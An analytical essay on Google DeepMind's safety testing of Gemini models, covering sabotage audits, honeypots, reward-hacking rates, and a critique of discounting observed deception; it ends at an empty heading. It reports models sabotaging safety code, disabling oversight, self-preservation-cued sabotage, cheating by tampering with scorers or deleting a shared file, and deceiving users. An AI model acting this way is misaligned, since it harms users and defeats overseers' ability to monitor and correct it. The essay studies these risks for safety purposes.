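The testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause catastrophic harm this way on its own during internal deployment. Google's experts agreed, reasoning that the model could not yet reliably carry out complex sabotage from start to finish without intervention.

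Google DeepMind describes the outside testers' findings as consistent with its own evaluations. The conclusions match, but the trends differ. Gemini 3 Pro did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's stealth and situational awareness tests, whereas the outside testers found that its ability to sabotage research had increased. This may be because sabotaging research takes machine learning skill, which had improved on some tasks. If so, a model could get better at sabotage without doing better on Google's stealth challenges.

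### Gram's simulated audits

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published work on whether Gemini models would commit sabotage. They built a tool called Gram (Gauging Realistic Agentic Misbehavior), in which one AI model, the auditor, simulates a workplace for a Gemini agent. The auditor starts from a short scenario description and invents the details of the workplace as the agent works, including what the agent's tools return.

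The researchers wrote 17 of these descriptions, all about coding and research. In some scenarios, a misaligned model would have a reason to protect itself or seek power. In the rest, the agent has a legitimate goal that it could advance through sabotage, which the user wouldn't want.

Gram builds on Petri, an earlier auditing tool whose auditor tries to provoke particular kinds of misbehavior. The researchers found that this led to unnatural conversations, with the auditor nudging the model toward misbehavior, often quite openly. Petri sometimes even writes the beginning of the model's response, including misaligned reasoning, so whatever follows is weak evidence of what the model would have done by itself. Gram's auditor can instead simulate the setting and observe. The researchers also ran a red-team version whose auditor behaves more like Petri's.

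Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with the red-teaming auditor. At the 8% rate, more than half of the misbehavior therefore seems to be a response to the auditor's pressure. The auditor's pressure can't explain the remaining 2–3%, but that figure is not an estimate of how often Gemini commits sabotage in ordinary work, because the researchers chose scenarios that gave the model a motive or a temptation, and most coding tasks offer neither.

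Gemini 3 models also produced notably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models. This could be because more capable models notice more opportunities to scheme, because the newer models are less well aligned, or because they are more willing to play along with a fictional scenario. In a discussion of the results, one researcher suspected that all three contributed. The researcher mentioned unpublished evidence that greater capability did not fully explain the increase, but had no good evidence about how much each cause contributed.

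### Role-play and overeagerness

Much of the sabotage in Gram came from excessive role-play. When Gemini detected that a scenario was fictional, it tended to go along with the story, and in a test of misalignment the obvious role is a misaligned AI. Gemini was right that these scenarios were fictional, but the danger is that it might one day treat a real deployment as a story too.

The researchers attributed most of the rest to excessive goal-seeking. Gemini sometimes pursued its assigned goal in ways that ignored the user's unstated limits. For example, an agent told to speed up a slow process might switch off a safety check because the check takes time. This looks more like a stable tendency, since it can occur in real work where nothing suggests a fictional scenario, and the researchers thought it became stronger as models became more capable. But the agent is trying too hard to do what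 the user asked rather than pursuing a secret aim.

To find out what triggered an incident, the researchers used another AI agent as an investigator. It rebuilt the incident as a fixed environment, confirmed that the misbehavior recurred, and then changed the prompt piece by piece. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing Gemini, and it committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs. When the investigator removed a sentence about "wiping model weights", the rate fell to 0.2%.

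The sentence might have given the model a motive to preserve itself, or it might have cued the model to act out a particular kind of story. Sabotage fell further when the investigator also removed the phrases that described the agent as powerful and its environment as a sandbox. Those phrases gave the model nothing to protect, so this result favors the second explanation.

Even if a model is role-playing, its behavior may still be harmful. The researcher who discussed the results argued that it is effectively a misalignment problem if a model's behavior depends too much on trigger phrases, because people will never avoid all of them. A real company's files, for example, could easily mention plans to replace one model with another.

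### Sabotage opportunities in real code

Krakovna and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wanted to avoid such contrived settings. They used honeypots, which in computer security are systems set up to lure and catch attackers. Theirs were coding tasks in alignment research codebases that Google actually uses. They didn't plant any vulnerabilities, because work on safety software already gives a model opportunities to weaken it.

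The tests used two formats. In code review, the model received a series of changes to a safety codebase and had to check them, fix bugs and suggest improvements. In agentic coding, it worked in a sandbox with a programmer's usual tools on tasks such as adding a feature. One of the code reviews included an upgrade to the model that Google uses to detect scheming. A misaligned model that understood this would have a reason to find an excuse to reverse the upgrade.

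The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash and preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. None of the models schemed when given only the task. The researchers then tried to imitate a misaligned model by adding two kinds of prompts. Some gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting legal personhood for large language models. Others, called agency prompts, encouraged it to pursue goals or think about its own situation.

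Scheming was rare with agency prompts alone. It occurred only in Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two of the ten variants, both of which the researchers had optimized for situational awareness. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generally needed less nudging and more readily played a role and took risks. Gemini 3 Pro often ignored the added goals and encouragement completely.

When a model schemes after its prompt gives it a hidden goal, it is mostly following instructions. But the researchers had not told it to commit sabotage, so the results do show that a model may choose sabotage to pursue a goal it is given. The behavior under the two agency prompts is harder to attribute to instructions, because those prompts contained no hidden goal. However, it depended on particular wording and occurred in only one of the three models.

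The absence of scheming in the baseline condition would mean little if the honeypots couldn't elicit scheming from any model. The researchers therefore ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on all of them with both a goal and an agency prompt, and it schemed more often than in the baseline condition in every one. The models schemed most in tasks involving code for monitoring models like themselves, where sabotage would be most useful to them.

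This makes the tests more convincing, but a prompted model is an imperfect stand-in for one that has acquired a goal in training. A model with a trained goal might be more patient or act only on exceptionally good opportunities. The plain condition is therefore good evidence that the tested models don't readily scheme during ordinary coding, but much weaker evidence about rare cases.

### How recognizing a test changed the behavior

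Evaluation awareness affected both studies. In Gram, Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognized that a scenario was a test. But sometimes this recognition led it to misbehave, for example when it interpreted the scenario as a test of its deception skills that it was supposed to pass.

Krakovna and colleagues saw a similar effect. The models they tested were more likely to scheme if they thought the researchers were testing their ability to scheme or expected them to adopt a goal of self-preservation. This misbehavior is partly confusion, since the model has misjudged what the testers want. It also makes propensity results hard to correct. If recognizing a test always made models behave better, researchers could treat the measured rate of misbehavior as a minimum, but here some of the misbehavior might disappear if the model believed the situation was real.

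The Google researchers gave no figures for how often each effect occurred in Gram. One of them said any average would depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

In the honeypots, few models showed any awareness of being tested, and those that did were mostly reacting to the goal and agency prompts. Low awareness is unsurprising because the tasks were more or less real work. But this result counts only awareness that models expressed without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found much higher awareness in similar sabotage tests of Claude models by asking the model to distinguish a test transcript from one of comparable real use.

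The Google researchers hadn't tried this comparison but expected it to give higher numbers for Gemini too. They saw such numbers as an upper limit, because a model can spot a test much more easily when it knows that one of two transcripts comes from a test than when it is given a single task with no warning.

### Gaming ordinary tasks

Early evidence of gaming by Gemini was fairly mild. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers straight into their programs or editing the test files. The researchers looked for cheating with hidden tests, AI judges, and checks for changes to the test files. Google's coding agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed some misaligned behavior, but the study reported explicit reward hacking only for the two rival agents.

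Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 hard cybersecurity challenges it solved. Google DeepMind counted both as solved because its experts thought the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them the intended way. This is weak evidence of a tendency to cheat, because an agent that has to break into a system would naturally take the easiest way in. Nothing indicates that the model hid what it had done.

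Gray Swan, an AI safety company, reported much higher rates in late 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios set in 11 environments, with Gray Swan running each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect, among other things. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

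Gray Swan had tested 20 models by early December 2026. The table shows some of the results. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are those Faisal reported.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
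| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate of all the models, averaging 62.8% over 25 scenarios without being told to cheat. An average that high can't come from only a few scenarios. If the model never cheated in nine of them, it would have to cheat in nearly every run of the other 16. This is the strongest evidence of a stable tendency in any of these studies, though the tendency is to take shortcuts and not necessarily to work against people. Some of the runs could also involve confusion. The agent that deleted the shared file may have missed that another team needed it, although it should have checked.

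Lower scores are harder to interpret. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats occasionally in many kinds of task, or that it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. Learning how it behaves in other situations would take more scenarios, not more runs of the same ones. Faisal notes that the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon is far too large to be chance, but chance might explain a gap of a few points between two models.

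Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The large difference between Google's own models suggests that the tendency to cheat depends on how a company trains a particular model and doesn't simply increase with capability. Cheating may also be related to more serious misbehavior. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed worse misalignment. Gray Swan's results cover only cheating on tasks, so they don't show that this has happened in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

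Doshi and Popa (2026) described the model in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* as one for agentic workflows, the kind of work in which Gray Swan found the cheating. Google had released the model without running the stealth and situational awareness tests, and a high rate of cheating alone would not have required them.

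## Whether missing abilities justify discounting observed deception

Google DeepMind devotes two sentences of its report to judging the deception in Gemini 3 Pro. It accepts that the behavior might affect users in rare situations when the model works as an agent, but concludes that this is "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm" because the model is not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

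### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro has a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances.
2. A misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth to cause severe harm.
3. Gemini 3 Pro has too little of both.
4. Its deceptive behavior is therefore very unlikely to cause severe harm.

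The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone, so it would have been the same at any rate of deception. Inability arguments are meant to work this way because they assume the model is hostile.

Step 2 is also broader than the research behind it. Elsewhere in the same report, Google DeepMind limits the claim to "the three threats we expect to be important", which are code sabotage, research sabotage and decision sabotage. The conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro has no such limit, so it also depends on the assumption, which Google DeepMind doesn't defend, that deception is very unlikely to cause severe harm in any other way. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's risk categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming.

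The outside testers may not share Google DeepMind's view of how much the deception matters. When they examined sabotage of AI research, they judged catastrophic harm unlikely. For deception, Google DeepMind attributes only the finding to the testers and concludes on its own that the finding is of low concern.

### The case for the argument

If severe harm requires an ability that a model lacks, the model can't cause it, whatever else it has. A forger who can't copy the watermark won't flood a country with fake banknotes, however much he wants to. If steps 2 and 3 are true, Google is right not to worry about severe harm from Gemini 3 Pro, even though the model deceives people.

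The research sabotage tests also provide some support for the conclusion, independent of the stealth and situational awareness scores. Gemini 3 Pro did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage in those tests, and such sabotage is much closer to the feared harm than finding a configuration file is. However, the tests cover only one of the three threats, and Google doesn't mention them when it discusses the deception.

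Another point in Google's favor is that propensities are hard to measure reliably. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Gemini's sabotage rates tended to fall close to zero when they made the simulated workplaces more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. The language of the prompt may matter too. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) compared six languages, including English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and found more scheming in languages that make up less of a model's training data. That study is correlational, so another difference between the languages could be the cause.

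A company that tied its duties to a measured rate of deception would therefore have to decide which prompts count, and it could lower the rate by choosing prompts less likely to elicit deception. Measured abilities also depend on prompts, but there testers can follow the simple rule of using the best performance they can get from the model.

This instability is a good reason not to rest a safety argument on good behavior in tests, but it doesn't justify dismissing bad behavior. Customers' prompts vary far more than testers' prompts, so if the deception depends on wording, some customers will probably use the wording that brings it out.

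### A trigger that fires for every model

Google could also argue that a rule based on any observed lie wouldn't help a company decide which models need more care, because every model would break it. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts tests by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models for scheming, in which OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro all schemed. The models introduced subtle errors, tried to disable oversight and often kept up a deception through several rounds of questioning. All 11 agents in the study of concealed failures also deceived their users.

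This rules out a trigger set at zero, but models misbehave at very different rates. Gray Swan's cheating rates, for example, ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported significant variation in safety between frontier models. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, judged Gemini worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on a group of safety measures that included deception. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, quoted this judgment in *Gemini 3* (2025) and agreed that Gemini was relatively unsafe in practical use. A trigger set at a high rate, or at a particularly worrying kind of deception, would flag only some models.

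### What the finding changes

Although the deception finding plays no part in Google's argument, it does affect how much depends on the argument being right. Suppose Google is 95% sure that a model lacks the abilities for severe harm. Even if the model is hostile, the chance that it could cause such harm is then no more than 5%. If Google also thinks there is only a 2% chance that the model is hostile, its overall estimate is 0.1%:

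0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

If testers found clear evidence of hostility, the worst-case estimate would stay at 5%, because it does not depend on the model having good intentions, but the overall estimate would rise from 0.1% towards 5%. These figures are invented, and the real increase would be smaller because a tendency to deceive in limited circumstances is much weaker evidence than hostility. Even so, a company that has lost some confidence in a model's intentions has more reason to double-check its abilities.

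*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a skeptical review of research on AI scheming, argues that a model that could scheme but has no inclination to do so poses a risk "of a different order" from one that is inclined to, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. On this view, lacking the ability and lacking the inclination are separate protections, and Gemini 3 Pro has at least partly lost one of them. The review also treats scheming as much less worrying when it is a form of following instructions, but readers can't tell whether that applies here without seeing the testers' prompts.

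The case for low risk in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes separate claims that the company's models are weak at deception on complex tasks and that they lack consistent dangerous goals. It also covers monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks high confidence in how well it brought out the models' deceptive abilities, but this matters less when the case also rests on other claims. If outside testers had found a substantial propensity for strategic deception in one of those models, that would have counted against the claim about goals, and Anthropic would have had to explain how much it weakened the case.

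### Harm that falls short of severe

Google's conclusion covers only severe harm. Mowshowitz objected that even rare, unstrategic deception can do "a lot of practical harm" to people who rely on a model. An agent might, for example, report that it has tested a company's backups when it hasn't. It doesn't have to outwit anyone, because nobody has a reason to check until a server fails and the company loses a year of records. Google calls such effects "user experience impacts", which makes them sound rather mild.

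Google can fairly reply that its framework covers severe risks and its other safety practices cover the rest. It also openly conceded the effects on users. But this reply limits how far Google can take the argument, because version 3.1 ties the threshold to significant harm.

Mowshowitz thought the model was "seriously misaligned in many ways", mostly in an everyday sense. It tended to invent stories and give users answers aimed at winning their approval. He still called it an excellent model and did not think Google was wrong to release it.

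### Whether severe harm needs stealth

Mowshowitz agreed with Google that Gemini 3 Pro posed no catastrophic risk but doubted that this was because it lacked stealth and situational awareness. Both abilities make a misaligned model more dangerous, but he denied that a catastrophe requires them. If a model were severely misaligned and highly capable but had neither ability, he "would not expect this to go well for us".

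Google would presumably answer that people would notice what such a model was doing and stop it. They would have to notice in time, understand what they saw and be willing to switch off a model that might be earning a lot of money. The thought experiment also has a weakness, since it is hard to picture a highly capable model that can't work out its own situation.

The disagreement makes little difference for Gemini 3 Pro, but it could for later models. Mowshowitz also thought the model was not especially close to causing trouble in machine learning research, so it may have been safe because its general abilities were still limited. If so, a later model could become dangerous while its stealth scores stayed low, and anyone applying Google's argument would still conclude that it was safe.

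### Oversight outside Google

How much stealth a model needs depends on who is watching it. Phuong and colleagues set the bar at the top human level for use inside Google. But Google's sentence about Gemini 3 Pro concerns deception that could come up in "real agentic deployments", which include its customers' deployments. A small firm might let a coding agent change the firm's software without review. An agent that can modify code and then run the automated tests unsupervised needs hardly any stealth because, as one reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out, it can in effect run any code.

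Barrett and colleagues found the evidence for this step weak, even for use inside Google. They called the comparison with employees "an intuitive analogy" because Google's paper contained no case studies or data to support it. In their view, the literature that Google cited on situational awareness showed that the ability comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that severe harm requires at least a basic level of it.

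In Google's defense, most customers with little oversight also control little that could cause severe harm. A power company or a bank has more at stake and usually supervises changes more closely. The objection is strongest for customers with both high stakes and weak oversight, and Google does not estimate how common they are.

Barrett and colleagues looked for such places using a car-industry method that rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they can control it. They thought exposure could be high if Google used the model across products such as Search, Android and Chrome, and they were unsure how well people could control the hazard. They concluded that the safety case needed much more rigorous support than Google had given it.

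### Deception that nobody caught

Testers can report only the deception they detect. If they catch 40 lies, the model may have told only those 40, or it may have told 400 and hidden the other 360. Frequent detection therefore doesn't show that a model is bad at hiding its deception.

Google could answer that the outside testers are unlikely to have missed much, because they built the scenarios and could probably see what the model had done. This makes their finding more reliable, but it also means that their catching the model is little evidence of how stealthy it is. A tester with a log of every action can spot a lie that would fool a user who sees only the agent's final message. Google has to rely on its stealth challenges to show that the model would not fool such a user.

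Testing models that are known to misbehave gives a better estimate of how much testers miss. Anthropic did this with two harmless models and three that openly committed sabotage. The human auditor identified all three sabotaging models with more than 97% confidence, but the automated auditing agent, working alone, found only one. Three models are far too few to give a reliable rate, but the result shows that automated checks can miss even open sabotage.

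Training a model not to deceive can make the problem worse. According to *Institutional AI*, interventions against scheming substantially reduced deceptive behavior but also taught models to scheme more carefully when they inferred they were in real use rather than a test. If Google trained Gemini to be more honest and testers then found fewer lies, Google would still have to find out whether the model had stopped lying or become better at it.

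### Tendencies in later models

Google's argument applies to one model's current abilities, which the company is working to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months after Gemini 3 Pro, was better at situational awareness. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that Google reported gains on the misalignment tests without details, and called it "rather unacceptable" to offer only quick summaries for a model that might be at the frontier. If Google discounts deception in each generation because the model lacks the prerequisite abilities, the first model to have them could also have an unaddressed tendency to deceive.

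A model's abilities can also increase after its release. Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who argued that a model's intelligence now depends on how much computation people use to run it. According to Brown, anyone willing to build a system with enough computation could already get far more out of existing models than Gemini 3 Deep Think offers. If a customer built such a system around Gemini 3 Pro, it would keep any tendency to deceive that the model learned in training but would be better at planning.

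However, Google repeats its tests on new frontier models, and a tendency in one model doesn't always carry over to the next. For example, Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less often on Gray Swan's benchmark than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The deception in Gemini 3 Pro therefore doesn't prove that its successors will deceive.

But Google can know whether a tendency has passed from one model to another only if it measures the tendency in both. Google gives the model's lack of stealth as its reason for low concern, but this is also a good reason to study deception now, while researchers can collect plenty of examples and learn what sets it off. Such examples will be much harder to find once a model can conceal its deception.

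### A hypothetical example with 100,000 runs

Many acts of deception might together do harm that none of them would do alone. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company runs an agent 100,000 times. The agent commits a deceptive act in 2% of the runs, and each of these acts has a 1% chance of going unnoticed:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 20

The agent commits 2,000 deceptive acts, and people catch all but 20. It is clearly bad at stealth, so step 3 of Google's argument, that the model lacks the abilities, holds in this example. Whether the 20 acts matter depends on step 2, the claim that severe harm requires great stealth.

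Suppose each of the 2,000 acts starts an attempt at severe harm, and an attempt succeeds only if *n* acts in a row go unnoticed. If acts go unnoticed independently of one another, the expected number of successful attempts is 2,000 × 0.01^*n*.

| Unnoticed acts needed in a row | Expected successful attempts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.002 |

Google's reasoning is very strong if severe harm requires a long campaign of sabotage. If the agent needs three unnoticed acts, we would expect one success in 500 repetitions of the full set of 100,000 runs. If it needs only one, we would expect the same clumsy agent to succeed 20 times in a single set. A single bad change was very costly at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, although a deceptive act would rarely occur somewhere so sensitive.

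The figures for two and three acts also depend on the chances being independent. A reviewer who misses one bad change because of tiredness may well miss the next. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI systems are more likely than people to fail in the same way at the same time, since many may be copies of one model. In the extreme case, if whoever misses the first act also misses the rest, three acts are as likely to succeed as one, and the expected number of successes is 20 again.

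The number of unnoticed acts also depends on what the company does about the 1,980 it notices. If it stops using the agent the first time it catches a deceptive act, it can expect only about 0.01 unnoticed acts before then, but if it corrects the agent each time and carries on, it can expect all 20. Google's comparison with employees fits the first policy better, because a company that catches an employee committing sabotage will normally fire that person. Someone who catches an AI agent in a lie may run it again, and Google may never hear about it.

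The 20 unnoticed acts could also each be too minor to matter alone. They could cause severe harm together only if they pushed in roughly the same direction. Anthropic lists this possibility first among its specific pathways to catastrophe, calling it "Diffuse Sandbagging on Safety-Relevant R&D". A model would do slightly worse work across a lot of safety research, and no single failure would be decisive.

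Google's researchers have some evidence that Gemini's misbehavior isn't coordinated in this way. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a 2026 post about Gram and the honeypot tests, concludes that current Gemini models "do not appear to be coherently misaligned". If one agent invents a test result and another makes up the contents of a file, these lies don't serve a common purpose.

Copies of a model that share a habit could still do cumulative damage, even if they have no common purpose. If every copy skips the same slow safety check, that check effectively disappears. The same researchers warned that Gemini's overeagerness "creates real risks for autonomous deployments". The damage would also grow with use, and at the rates in the example, 100 million runs would produce 20,000 unnoticed acts.

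### Ignoring, recording or acting on an observation

When testers observe deception in a model below the threshold, a company can ignore the observation, record and investigate it, or let it trigger formal duties, such as a residual risk assessment before deployment.

Google's argument does not justify ignoring observed deception. Its conclusion does not rule out less severe harm, and it applies only while the model lacks the abilities needed for deceptive alignment. Google did not ignore the deception either, since its experts reviewed the tests and the company published the finding.

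Google DeepMind's next steps are less clear. It promised to keep monitoring the model's more frequent use of manipulative techniques, but made no such promise in its passage on deception. It did describe outside tests in general as a baseline for judging later improvements. It also wrote that these tests had "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and mitigating risk, which is a generous reading because the results included substantial deception.

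Recording and investigating the deception fits the argument best. It takes little effort and doesn't require Google to believe that severe harm is likely. Google could publish how often the model deceived people and in what circumstances, check whether the behavior persists in more realistic settings, and repeat the tests on each new model. Its researchers already do much of this for sabotage with Gram. Such work can also lead to improvements. Anthropic found in earlier simulations that frontier models would resort to blackmail, and has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behavior in those tests.

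Google DeepMind will need these records under its own rules. Once a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness threshold, the company may consider the "historical incidence" and severity of related events when it decides how strong the safeguards must be. Much of that history will come from models that were below the threshold, so it will exist only if someone recorded it at the time. Such findings could go in an alignment assessment like the one in the Gemini 4 Argon report, which is separate from the threshold assessments.

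Published details would also let outsiders check Google's reasoning. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents, including the Gemini 3 Pro report, and their companion frameworks. Samadi found these documents stronger when an outside reader could reconstruct how the evidence led to the decision. Samadi doesn't discuss the passage on deception, but it would do badly by this standard because it omits how often the model deceived people and how far the model was from the threshold.

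The argument supports Google in not treating every observed lie as a sign of severe risk, but it doesn't rule out a narrower trigger for formal duties. For example, a high rate of deception that the prompt didn't encourage, or a single unprompted attempt to weaken oversight, could oblige Google to rerun the stealth tests and explain in writing why the model still couldn't cause severe harm. This trigger would not apply to every model, since Krakovna and colleagues saw no unprompted scheming in the three Gemini models they tested. It might well have applied to Gemini 3.8 Flash and so required the stealth tests that Google skipped.

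A trigger could also bring in outside reviewers. Google currently both receives the testers' findings and decides how much they matter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for involving outside experts only "as needed", without specifying when or in what role. Anthropic has said that it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google could adopt a similar rule for cases in which it cites missing abilities as a reason to discount observed deception.

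## The Gemini 4 assessment

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* listed misalignment as an exploratory area alongside four main risk domains. Eleven months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devoted a long chapter to loss of control. The chapter covers the framework's thresholds and includes two broader risk assessments and an assessment of the model's alignment, or how well its behavior matches what its developers want. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach to the model on October 13 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

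### The threshold assessments

Google assessed Argon against the CCLs and the TCL in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework. The TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind can rely on a model's lack of these abilities if it is below the TCL, but also requires a residual risk assessment if the model reaches it.

The chapter's holistic assessment of loss-of-control risks looks much like the residual risk assessment that the TCL requires. It sets out main findings, a scope and key assumptions. This doesn't by itself mean that Argon reached the TCL, because Google is free to assess a model this way before it has to. The holistic assessment would be a second line of argument for a model below the level, so Google could tolerate a mistake in it, but Google's argument would depend mostly on it if the model were at the level.

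The key assumptions deserve particular attention in either case. The inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on the assumption that companies would supervise AI systems at least as well as they supervise staff. An assessment that relies on safeguards needs more such assumptions, for instance that monitoring covers everywhere the model can act.

### AI research at Google

The other holistic assessment concerns machine learning research. Google reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also reports that some components of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

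These findings are compatible because the slow parts of a project limit its overall speed. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

If AI does 20% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 82% of its former time, a speedup of about 1.22 times. Even if that 20% took no time, the speedup would be only 1.25 times.

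The first finding is evidence against the model having reached acceleration level 1, the CCL for models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, but it is weaker evidence about control. An agent could write all the code for a safety monitor while the project barely sped up, because people still spent weeks choosing experiments and waiting for results. Human involvement helps against sabotage only if people look at the work the model could sabotage. If they decide what to build and an agent decides how, they may never read that work.

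### Specification gaming, cheating and overreach

The alignment assessment covers three related tendencies. Specification gaming usually means satisfying the wording of a task but not its purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. Cheating is broader and includes breaking a rule the agent knows about. An agent overreaches when it does something nobody authorized, such as changing a colleague's access rights to finish its job sooner.

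None of these requires a hidden goal, and Google's researchers had already attributed much of the sabotage in earlier Gemini models to excessive goal-seeking. Results on these tendencies wouldn't show whether a model was scheming, since a model could do poorly without scheming and a schemer would have every reason to behave well on routine tasks.

The tendencies still matter for control, because an agent that switches off a safety check to save time disables it just as fully as one whose goal was to remove it. The tendencies can also differ between closely related models, as Gray Swan's cheating rates for two other Gemini 4 models show, so Google can't assume that one Gemini 4 model behaves like another.

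An alignment assessment can find such tendencies by recording what a model did in a range of situations. To justify deploying the model, Google would also need to argue that those situations resemble real use, that the model didn't behave better because it recognized them as tests, and that the remaining misbehavior is rare enough for the safeguards to handle.

### If Google can no longer show inability

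Once a model has both abilities that Phuong and colleagues call prerequisites for scheming, the inability argument no longer works. The case then has to rest on the model's propensities, safeguards, or both.

The expected number of unnoticed sabotage attempts is roughly the number of tasks, times the rate at which the model attempts sabotage, times the share of attempts that the safeguards miss. The table assumes one million tasks and uses invented rates.

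| Rate of attempts | Attempts | Unnoticed if safeguards miss 1% | Unnoticed if safeguards miss 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Low propensity and good safeguards can compensate for each other, but good safeguards are easier to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a model attempts sabotage in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, testers would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without an attempt. Each task would have to look real to the model and offer a genuine opportunity for sabotage. Testing safeguards takes less work because a red team can order the model to attack. If the safeguards caught all 299 attacks in a test, Google could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind.

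Another advantage of safeguards is that Google can keep assuming the worst about the model's goals. Google asks whether a hostile model would get caught, much as it used to ask whether a hostile model would be capable enough. An argument from propensity gives up that assumption, so it is only as good as the evidence that the model is not hostile.

If the model plays the attacker in red-teaming, it can hold back, which will make the safeguards look better than they are. Human attackers avoid this problem but may miss strategies the model would find. Testers can compare human and model attacks, or train a copy of the model to attack as well as it can, but neither method rules out a strategy the model has withheld.

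The two factors in the table may not be independent either. Suppose most copies of a model never attempt sabotage, but the rare attempts come when the model judges that nobody is watching closely. The safeguards would then miss a larger share of real attempts than of the red team's attacks, and multiplying the two measured rates would give too low a figure.

Google describes its safeguards for Argon in a separate chapter on mitigations, which includes a section on AI control that covers monitoring and prevention. In AI safety research, "control" means measures intended to work even if the model is trying to defeat them.

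### How readable the reasoning is

Google's plan has been to read a model's chain of thought once it can no longer rely on the model being incapable of deceptive alignment. Its evidence from Gemini 3 Pro was encouraging, with 99.98% of transcripts rated comprehensible and 99.85% rated informative about the output. At those rates, a million transcripts would include about 200 that a monitor couldn't understand and 1,500 that didn't help to explain the output.

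Those numbers are small enough that people could investigate most of the exceptions, or at least treat them with suspicion. A transcript that passes both ratings but still leaves something out is a harder problem. For example, an agent might make two changes to a file and explain the first, a routine bug fix, clearly and at length, but not mention the second, which weakens a permission check. The transcript would be comprehensible and informative about the output, but a monitor that reads only the reasoning would find nothing wrong.

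So the ratings show that there was something worth reading, but they don't measure how often a monitor would catch a harmful plan. To measure that, Google would have to plant or provoke such plans and count how many the monitor missed. The figures are also for a model from November 2025, and more capable models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models in general are becoming harder to monitor.

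This is a problem for the argument from safeguards. Google most needs monitoring for models that have become too capable for an inability argument, and the written reasoning of those models is likely to reveal less.

### The Trajectory Labs experiment

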